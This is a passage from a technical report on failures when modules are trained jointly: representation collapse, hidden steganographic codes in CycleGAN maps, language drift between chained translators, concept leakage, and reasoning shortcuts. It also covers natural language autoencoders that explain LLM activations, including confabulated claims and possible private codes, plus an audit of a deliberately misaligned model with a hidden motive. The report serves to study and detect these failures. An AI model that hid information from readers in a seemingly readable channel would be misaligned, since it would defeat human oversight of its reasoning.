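The projector, however, contains batch normalisation, which subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and rescales the result. Suppose H is 100.1 for one image and 99.9 for another. Subtracting the average gives 0.1 and −0.1, and rescaling gives 1 and −1. The penalty on Z would be the same if H had been 1 and −1, so the penalty does nothing to remove the large component that all the images share.

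In LeWorldModel, differences between images accounted for about 0.01% of H's sum of squares before training. After one pass through the data with the penalty, they accounted for 3–5% of H's sum of squares, compared with 30–42% of Z's.

Sun and colleagues trained each version on four tasks with ten random seeds. They called a run collapsed if differences between images made up less than 5% of H at the end of training, and degraded if that share was 5–50%. Flash and MATH are two implementations of attention, a standard calculation inside the network. The last two columns show results after one of the two passes through the data.

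| Training | Normal | Degraded | Collapsed | Task success | Effective rank of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, Flash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 24.1% | 69.4 |
| Penalty on Z, Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 31.9% | 14.5 |
| Penalty on Z, MATH | 0 | 10 | 0 | 32.0% | 17.3 |
| Penalty on Z and SADL, Flash | 10 | 0 | 0 | 65.0% | 52.7 |

The penalty on Z reduced the number of complete failures but produced no normal runs. Switching to MATH moved every run out of the collapsed category without improving task success, so the distinction between "degraded" and "collapsed" probably matters less than it seems. An untrained model succeeded 21.5% of the time.

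Effective rank is misleading for the runs without a penalty. They had the highest value in the table because almost all the real differences between images had disappeared, leaving only numerical noise, which is spread across many directions. A test for collapse that uses effective rank therefore also needs to measure how much variation there is.

SADL adds a penalty on H itself. It scores how varied H is and how well that variation reaches Z, then compares the lower score with what Z requires. If that score falls short, the penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the score and the requirement. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.

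Applying the penalty to H may matter more than the adaptive design. On INTACT, another control model, an ordinary variance and covariance penalty on H also kept all 15 runs normal across five penalty strengths. Its worst run succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% for SADL. Sun and colleagues caution that their explanation applies only to projectors with batch normalisation, and their models were small.

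### Training an image encoder with a diffusion model

The clearest recent example of collapse in joint training comes from image generation. In a latent diffusion system, an encoder compresses each image into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from codes. To create a new image, it gradually turns pure noise into a code, which the decoder converts into pixels.

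Engineers normally train the encoder and decoder first and then freeze them. If the diffusion loss could also update the encoder, the codes might become easier to generate. In training, the system mixes a code z with random noise ε, and the diffusion model V learns to predict the difference between them:

zₜ = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

L = mean of |V(zₜ, t) − (ε − z)|²

Here t is between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. The encoder affects both the model's input and its target. If the encoder gives every image the same code c, the model can calculate the noise exactly as ε = (zₜ − (1 − t)·c)/t, and the loss falls to zero.

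The reconstruction loss discourages discarding information, because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from one code. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the same conflict between losses in a text generator, where the reconstruction loss made the codes larger and the diffusion loss made them smaller. According to *GenFirst* (2026), adding the two kinds of loss can lead to collapse if engineers do not balance them properly.

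Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trace the problem to two parts of the diffusion loss, the model's prediction error and how much the clean code can still vary given the noisy one. With a frozen encoder, training can reduce only the prediction error, but a trainable encoder can also reduce the variation by making all the codes alike. In their experiment, the effective rank of the codes fell to nearly 1 and the reconstruction loss hardly improved.

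A stop-gradient on the target code slowed the collapse but did not prevent it, because the diffusion loss could still change the encoder through the noisy input. Wang and Zhang then also had the model predict the clean code instead of the difference between code and noise. The two targets are equivalent apart from a weighting when the codes are fixed, but with a trainable encoder the change stopped the collapse. They argue that a prediction containing random noise varies in more directions than the codes do, while stable training of this kind needs the prediction to vary in fewer directions than the codes.

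*SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) kept the gradient and added a loss on the pixels. When the researchers trained everything together without the pixel loss, the diffusion model predicted the codes almost perfectly, but the decoded predictions looked quite different from the original images. This alone does not prove that the codes had lost information, because if two images' codes differ by only 0.01, an error of 0.01 is tiny but still large enough to confuse the images. The failed reconstructions in Wang and Zhang's experiment are stronger evidence of lost information.

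The extra loss uses the diffusion model's estimate of the clean code, ẑ = zₜ − t·V(zₜ, t). The decoder turns ẑ into an image, and the loss measures how far that image is from the original. The original image is a fixed target, so making all the codes identical would raise this loss. The loss probably also discourages very small codes. An ordinary decoder can scale small codes back up, but here the added noise would swamp them first.

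Zhang and colleagues trained some versions in which the diffusion loss updated the encoder and others in which a stop-gradient prevented this. The table shows each version's Fréchet inception distance (FID) after 80 training passes through the ImageNet dataset. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Each row adds a component to the version in the row above.

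| System | Gradient to encoder blocked | Gradient to encoder allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic joint system | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| With pixel loss | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| With improved networks | 7.52 | 3.66 |
| With alignment to a vision model | 3.47 | 1.69 |

Training the encoder first, which is the usual approach, scored an FID of 13.02. The gradient from the diffusion model more than doubled the FID without the pixel loss, but halved it with the pixel loss. Both columns use the same components, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gradient, which most of the speech experiments did not do. This is strong evidence that joint training can help once something prevents collapse.

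The last row trains the codes and the diffusion model's internal features to resemble those of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. REPA-E, a method from 2025, uses a similar alignment. Wang and Zhang explain that it blocks the diffusion loss from updating the encoder but lets the alignment loss pass back through the diffusion model to the encoder. Zhang and colleagues list its FID as 3.46 after 80 passes and 1.83 after 800. The first figure nearly matches their own 3.47 with the diffusion gradient blocked. SpeeDiff's 1.69 suggests that blocking the gradient gives up some of the benefit, although the two systems also use different networks.

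A gentler option is to introduce the gradient gradually. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* multiplies the diffusion gradient reaching the encoder by a coefficient that rises from nearly 0 to 1 during training. This gives the encoder time to learn codes that the decoder can use, while the diffusion model trains from the start.

SpeeDiff's encoder and decoder also still reconstructed images well, with an FID of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for a standard encoder and decoder trained separately. To test whether the codes were useful only to the diffusion model trained jointly with the encoder, Zhang and colleagues froze the finished encoder and trained a new diffusion model from scratch. After 80 passes, the new model's FID was 1.73, almost as good as the 1.69 from joint training.

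## How can modules pass hidden information through a readable interface?

Requiring the second module to rebuild a fixed original from the first module's output avoids complete collapse, but the loss only measures how well the original is rebuilt. The first module's output has to contain all the information needed to do this, but that information can take any form, so a person reading the output may miss some of it.

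Suppose one module turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Half the roofs are red and half are grey, but the maps are supposed to show every roof in the same grey. If 1 stands for red and 0 for grey, the second module's best guess for every roof is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Now suppose the first module draws red roofs one brightness level lighter than grey ones, on a scale of 256 levels. The maps look the same to a person, but the second module can then recover every colour, and the error falls to zero.

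Modules can pass hidden information through a private code, which a person reading the interface doesn't see or would misread. Such a code can lower the loss whenever the original contains more than the interface is meant to show. For instance, a recording contains a voice as well as words, which is why the speech chain needed a speaker vector alongside the transcript.

### A hidden signal in generated maps

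CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Module F turns a photograph x into a map, and module G turns a map y into a photograph. Two other networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G learn to fool them, which makes the generated maps look like real maps. A consistency loss covers both round trips:

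L = |G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

Chu and colleagues then tested the system on photographs it had not seen in training, and the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The reconstruction had the dots in exactly the right places, although that part of the map looked solid grey. Nearly every photograph gave similar results.

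To find the missing information, they increased the contrast within each small area of the map, which revealed a fine pattern in regions that had looked empty. They then added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise, and saving a map as a JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal, not in the streets and buildings that a person would see.

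Changes to the hidden signal could be combined. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph of a grass field, separately edited one in at a second location, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one change to a map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended partly on the rest of the image.

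They connect this to adversarial examples, inputs with a tiny change that makes a network produce a very different output. Starting from almost any map, they could use gradient descent to find an imperceptible change that made G output a chosen photograph, x*. That search minimises |G(y) − x*|. The consistency loss has the same form, except that F produces the map, so training F is in effect a continual search for adversarial maps. G trains too, and becomes more sensitive to such maps. The change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank during training, which suggests that the two modules had adapted to each other.

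Later methods disrupt the hidden code by adding noise to the generated image, blurring it or compressing it before it is translated back. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these methods. Noise removes a faint signal, but the intended task remains impossible because an ordinary street map cannot show roof colours. *StegoGAN* therefore sends content that has no match in the other type of image through a separate internal channel, and adds noise to the image to block the hidden channel. For example, maps have place names and aerial photographs do not. An ordinary CycleGAN can hide the names in a normal-looking photograph and restore them afterwards. It may also add made-up names when it draws a map from a real photograph, which the separate channel helps to prevent.

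### When two translators stop using English

Words leave less room for hidden signals than pixels do, but their meanings can change. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) joined a French–English translator to an English–German translator. They had pretrained both on translated talks, so the sentences passed from one to the other started out as English. They then fine-tuned the pair on image captions, using only the French and German versions.

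The second translator learned to produce the correct German caption from the English message. The first trained with REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the second translator gave to the correct German. This reward did not require the message to be English. The researchers used human-written English captions only to measure how far the messages had drifted.

They tried two additions to the reward. One was the log-probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English. The other, visual grounding, used a pretrained model that matches captions with pictures to score how well the message fitted the image. With both additions, the reward is

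R = log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(image | message)

where β₁ and β₂ set their weights. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the jointly trained systems. The language model in these rows learned from Wikipedia text.

| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
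| Both translators | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training without the additions raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second translator achieved about three-quarters of the German gain without any drift.

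Many of the messages were visibly garbled. One described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black watching", followed by the word "table" six times, yet the German translation mentioned an older man. Other changes were harder to spot. One model used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference contained "child". No training example linked the two words, so the new meaning must have developed between the translators. A person who read "a punk sitting" would understand the phrase but get the wrong idea of the picture.

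A language model can correct broken grammar but cannot detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the message should describe two elephants and a lion, but "democracy is a political system" would also be good English. Grounding rules out that sentence because it does not fit the picture. The "punk" type of substitution still occurred occasionally with the language model alone, but they saw none when they combined it with grounding.

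The language model's training data had a larger effect than the images, however. Using a language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia raised the English score to 25.05 without any images, and adding images raised it to 26.24. Both changes also improved the German translations, so the system did not need the drift to translate accurately. The second translator had learned from real English, and it probably worked better when its input stayed close to real English.

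### Seeded iterated learning

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that reduced drift without images or an outside language model. In the paper, the sender is the module that writes the message and the receiver is the module that reads it. The method repeats four steps.

1. Copy the current sender and receiver, which are the students, to make teachers.
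2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many inputs, and train the student sender to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to understand its messages.

The short imitation phase acts as a filter because a student that sees few examples can learn regular patterns more easily than odd, inconsistent ones. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which supports this explanation.

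Lu and colleagues tested the method on the same French–English–German task, but trained the sender with straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

An alternative to seeded iterated learning is to add a loss on the original translation data, which trains the intermediate English directly. In a comparison of the two methods, a small weight on this loss did not stop the drift. A large weight preserved the English slightly better than seeded iterated learning did, but the German score was 3.6 points lower.

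When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and returned to ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. Training on the task loss therefore still causes drift, even after thousands of steps in which the English stayed good. The method also needs fairly good English to start with, and it still produced sentences with the wrong meaning, especially with rare words.

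### Codes in concept scores and selected text

A similar code can appear when the interface consists of concept scores, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a model identifies birds from features such as "red wing", and two species have red wings. If the first module gives "red wing" a probability of 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, a person would read both scores as "yes", and the concept accuracy is perfect. The second module can still use the difference to tell the species apart.

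An intermediate loss discourages leakage only weakly. With the usual loss, −log p, a score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.99 gives 0.010. Joint training will still favor the lower score if using it to tell the species apart reduces the end loss by more than the 0.095 difference. Such leakage could explain why the single-concept model described earlier predicted its target much better than the true concept allowed. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the extra digits, but the first module could still use a wrong "yes" as a signal.

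Selected text can carry a code as well. Suppose a selector picks a few words from a film review, and a classifier uses only those words to label the review positive or negative. If the selector can infer the label from the full review, it can pick a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. It could also signal the label by position, picking the first word for positive and the last for negative. The classifier would then be right every time, but the selected text wouldn't show the evidence for the label, as it is supposed to. Even without a code, the modules can get stuck with a poor choice of words because each adapts to the other's early behaviour.

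A classifier trained separately on ordinary reviews would expose the comma code, because it would not have learned to interpret a lone comma. A new classifier trained on the selector's output could learn the code too, so it would not expose it.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a round trip whose interface is ordinary prose. They wanted to make a language model's internal state readable. That state consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

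A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both built from copies of the model under study. That model, called the target model, stays frozen.

- **The activation verbaliser** receives one activation and writes an explanation of it. The activation takes the place of a special word in a fixed prompt, and the verbaliser then generates text as usual.
- **The activation reconstructor** receives only the explanation. It runs the text through the early layers of the model, up to the layer that the activation came from, and converts the result into a predicted activation.

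If h is the activation, z the explanation and AR the reconstructor, the loss is

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

over many activations and sampled explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If predicting the average has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

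Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text cut off at random points and described what a language model might be "thinking" at each point. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the descriptions. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

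The main stage needs no descriptions from Claude. Each step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Sample explanations from the verbaliser, several per activation in the versions for open models.
3. Give each explanation the reward −|h − AR(z)|², and use reinforcement learning to make explanations with higher rewards more likely.
4. Use the same explanations to train the reconstructor by regression, with the original activations as targets.

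No gradient passes between the modules, because the reconstructor is held fixed when the reward is computed within each step. The modules still adapt to each other over many steps, as the two translators did.

The FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs. The explanations also increasingly helped other models predict the text and the target model's behaviour, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

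Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs, 2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. With an NLA, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Without one, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

### Why the explanations stay readable

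The reconstruction loss does not require readable text. In some early experiments without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start with preventing this in later runs. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving far from how it behaved just after the warm start, which plays a similar role to the language-model reward in the translation experiment.

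Readable text could also contain a private code. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relied on particular wordings or the order of the points, these changes should have caused a large drop in FVE. The drops were small and did not grow during training.

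Two other rewrites, one removing contradictory claims and one condensing the explanation to two or three sentences, reduced the FVE considerably. The effect may have grown late in training. Both rewrites also remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

An editing experiment gives some evidence that the words keep their usual meaning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation of its activation, changing rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

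Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that NLA training would probably degenerate into hidden codes under enough optimisation pressure, although they have not seen this in their runs. They also considered whether the verbaliser would simply copy out the text the model had read. They found partial copying, but the verbaliser cannot copy a whole text because its explanations are under 500 tokens and the texts are longer.

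### False claims that fit the theme

The explanations contain many false statements, though these usually fit the theme of the passage. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a specific source that the passage did not mention. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026) cites figures from the original work showing that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

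The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. One reason may be that some false claims help reconstruction. Deleting a false claim that fit the theme did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim, because a claim that names the wrong Korean source, for example, still gives the reconstructor evidence that the passage is about Korean history.

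Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words, and checking important findings by other methods. Claims about what the model is thinking are the main reason for building an NLA, but they are much harder to check than claims about a passage, which a reader can compare with the passage.

### Do good reconstructions mean good explanations?

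Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this only tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A text could pass that test without describing the activation, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

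An early result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this objection. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the activations contained.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* tests the objection by warm-starting an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on false descriptions. The researchers had Claude write these so that they were still related to each text, then trained the NLA in the usual way.

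| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE), although one's claims were about eleven times as likely to be plausible. The score would therefore have been almost no help in detecting the difference. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible.

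These results do not prove that the second NLA used a private code. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, which would be a private code.

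Training removed text that carried no information. When every description in the warm start ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps. The explanations have a length limit, so a sentence that never changes wastes space. But a false claim that varies with the activation carries information, so the loss does not favor removing it.

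*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models. The explanations became more specific, and a separate model could use them to distinguish a text in which Alice lends Bob a book from one in which Bob lends Alice a book. But false or unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's researchers had also seen the writing get worse, but they had not seen the rate of false claims rise. The difference could come from the models or from how each group counted claims.

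Lek and colleagues also identify information that does not affect the reconstruction loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no more accurate than before, and the explanation receives no extra reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify "right" and earns a reward. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, slowed the growth of false claims and produced fewer writing defects. It still rewards any wording that helps prediction, even if the wording is false.

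### What rewriting can miss

A paraphrase changes the wording of a claim but usually keeps the claim. If an explanation names the wrong king and the reconstructor has learned to treat that king as a signal for something else, a paraphrase or even a French translation will still contain the signal. Rewriting tests can therefore detect codes in wording, punctuation or order, but they are much less likely to detect codes in false facts.

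In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) instead changed one claim at a time. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present. The score held steady when Dingeto paraphrased the text but collapsed when Dingeto masked the main content words. This suggests that the NLA relied on the text's general subject, and gives no sign of a code in the details.

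Private codes did appear in a smaller, artificial setting. Dingeto built short texts by filling in fixed templates, so every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false details. In one case, the explanation filled in a detail that the target model had not read yet, and the reconstructor used that word as a signal.

To confirm that these were private codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's output. The share of coded details that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details kept their effect. If the new reconstructor were just weaker, true details should have lost their effect too. This test can catch a code made of false facts, which paraphrasing would leave intact.

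Engineers could also rewrite explanations during training as well as afterwards. If an unrelated model paraphrased every explanation before the reconstructor received it, a code that depended on exact wording would earn no reward, though a code made of false facts could still get through.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes how the target model is trained. Small added networks learn to predict chosen facts from the model's activations during training, which keeps those facts easy to read. In the artificial setting, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the explanations were right about the chosen facts only 44–46% of the time.

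A separate linear probe was more reliable there. Dingeto edited explanations to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. These edits removed about 87% of the penalty the false claims would otherwise have caused. The probe still ranked a true claim above a false one about 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on a model trained without RECAP. But RECAP covers only facts that engineers choose in advance, and the main attraction of an NLA is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

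## Why can a correct final answer leave the intermediate concepts wrong?

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network maps the input to concepts, and fixed rules turn those concepts into a label. The rules can't adapt to the network, so the two can't develop a private code the way two trained modules can. But the network can still learn the wrong concepts, because different concepts often lead to the same label.

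Suppose a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Engineers train it on dashcam images with the correct action for each, but nobody labels the pedestrians or the lights. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the car still stops at the right times. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce reasoning shortcuts, in which the rules are right but the concepts are wrong. A spurious program in semantic parsing is a similar failure, except that the error is in the program.

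If a car must stop for either a red light or a pedestrian, a network can swap the two concepts without changing the usual loss. The loss depends on the probability of the label, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Exchanging the two numbers gives the same probability and therefore the same loss.

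The table shows how accurate the system would be if the four combinations of pedestrian and red light were equally common.

| What the network reports | Action | Pedestrian | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two concepts swapped | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Both reported as a red light | 100% | 50% | 75% |

This does no harm if the engineers only need the action. But they might reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. Marconato and colleagues point out that the ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

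### Two rules on two bits

Let c be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(c) the combination the network reports, and β(c) the label that the rules give. The relabelling α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every c in the training data.

In the smallest useful example, each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. One shared module reads each image separately, so it can map the two digits to bits in only four ways. The rule is either exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when the bits differ, or AND, which gives 1 when both are 1. The training data contains all four pairs of digits.

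| Map | Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Fits XOR | Fits AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Swap | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |

Swapping 0 and 1 never changes whether two bits differ, so XOR has one shortcut. The swap fails for AND because the module would read (0, 0) as (1, 1) and give the label 1 instead of 0.

AND rules out shortcuts only if the training data covers the right pairs. If (1, 1) is missing, every remaining label is 0, so a module that always outputs 0 fits perfectly. If (0, 0) is missing too, a module that swaps 0 and 1 also fits. For XOR, all four maps fit if both pairs with different bits are missing.

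### How many shortcuts does a task have?

Every map that fits the training data, other than the intended one, is a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues identify four things that control how many shortcuts there are: the rules, the concept combinations in the data, the loss, and the maps the network can learn.

Whether a module reads the images separately or together makes a large difference even with two bits. A module that reads both images together can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map fits the labels if it sends every pair to one with the same label. XOR has two pairs for each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit. AND has three pairs with the label 0 and one with the label 1, so 3³ × 1 = 27 fit. One of those 27 is the correct map, so AND has 26 shortcuts when one module reads the bits together, but none when a shared module reads them separately.

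In general, M combinations with the same label multiply the number of maps that fit by M^M. One version of the driving example has three concepts, and only one of their eight combinations allows the car to go (a green light, no red light and no pedestrian). The other seven all mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit. More images do not help if the data already includes all eight combinations.

The concepts are safe if every label comes from exactly one combination of concepts, but few useful tasks are like that. A weaker condition, for a shared module that reads k images separately, is that k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 give different sums. AND meets it too, but XOR does not.

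To see why this helps, suppose the module misreads a fraction ε of 0s as 1s. It will misread both images in about ε² of the pairs (0, 0), and under this condition the label must then be wrong. A low label error therefore forces ε to be small, provided that such pairs occur in the data. The bound that Marconato and colleagues give has the form

concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

With two images, even a label error of 0.01% allows a concept error of about 1%, multiplied by the constant.

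A network can also spread its probability over several shortcuts. In the usual probabilistic systems, every such mixture combines definite maps like those in the table, so ruling out the definite maps also rules out the mixtures. Some systems based on fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, lack this guarantee.

### When the system also learns the rules

With AND, correct answers no longer guarantee correct concepts if the system learns the rule as well as the concepts. The first module can swap 0 and 1, and the second can learn to output 1 only when both reported bits are 0. Every label is correct, but both modules differ from what the designers intended. As in the two-parameter example at the start of the report, the second module undoes the change made by the first.

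*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Bortolotti and colleagues on joint reasoning shortcuts, where the rules are learned along with the concepts. If no definite pair of wrong concepts and matching rules fits the data, no mixture of such pairs fits either, and training can recover the intended solution. This condition is harder to meet than with fixed rules, because learned rules can compensate for wrong concepts.

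Engineers sometimes let the network learn its own concepts and name them afterwards by comparing them with a few labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues explain that this can work if the network has only shuffled the names. But if it labels two different digits as 6, renaming cannot separate them.

### How hard is it to check a task?

Ideally, engineers would check a task for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues treat this check as a puzzle in which a solver must find every map that satisfies the rules. They prove three results about how hard the puzzle is in the worst case.

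- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly verify a shortcut once it has been found, but no known method can always prove that none exists without a search that may grow exponentially.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder still.
- Finding the smallest set of extra facts that removes them all is NP-hard.

Engineers can still check small tasks for shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues provide a solver-based procedure that either finds the shortcuts or proves there are none. Another tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts when an exact count would take too long.

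Simpler tests for shortcuts, such as swapping two concept values and checking whether the rules still hold, can miss some of them. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three concepts, 0, 1 and 2, that must follow one another in a cycle. Every swap breaks the rules, but changing 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 satisfies them.

Their analysis mostly considers maps that give each concept a different name, which can also hide shortcuts. One of their tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended map fits if all five names must differ, but if names can repeat, the network can also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. It makes sense to include such maps, since a neural network could learn them and the solver can search for them.

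### Experiments on digits and driving

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with images of handwritten digits, using only the answers as labels. In 40,000 evaluations, a model misread a digit but still gave the right answer 94 times. All 94 cases were multiplications whose answer was zero, as the theory predicts, because if one digit is 0, the other can be anything without changing the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead.

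Most of these cases were probably ordinary misreadings that the zero happened to hide. Xu estimated that independent mistakes at each model's usual rate would have produced 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed. The remaining third or so seems to come from training on the answers. The total is small, probably because each digit also appears in other problems where misreading it would change the answer.

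Shortcuts are much more damaging when the training data leaves out many combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd is a digit-addition task in which each training pair has two even digits or two odd digits, while each test pair has one of each. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that DeepProbLog, a standard neuro-symbolic system, had an F1 score of 4% on the digits. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the system had probably learned consistent but wrong labels. Some pairs of equal digits must also have been missing from the training data, or the module must have read the two digits together. If it had read each digit separately and seen every equal pair, sums such as 5 + 5 = 10 would have fixed the value of each digit, even without mixed pairs.

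In BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images, a network must make four yes-or-no decisions about what the car may do. Xu found that the dataset's rules use 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, which have 2²⁰ possible combinations. The four decisions have at most 16 combinations, so each corresponds to an average of at least 65,536 combinations of concepts. For instance, "the road is clear" is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle, so a network that mistakes a rider for a car still correctly concludes that the road is not clear.

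### Comparing the remedies

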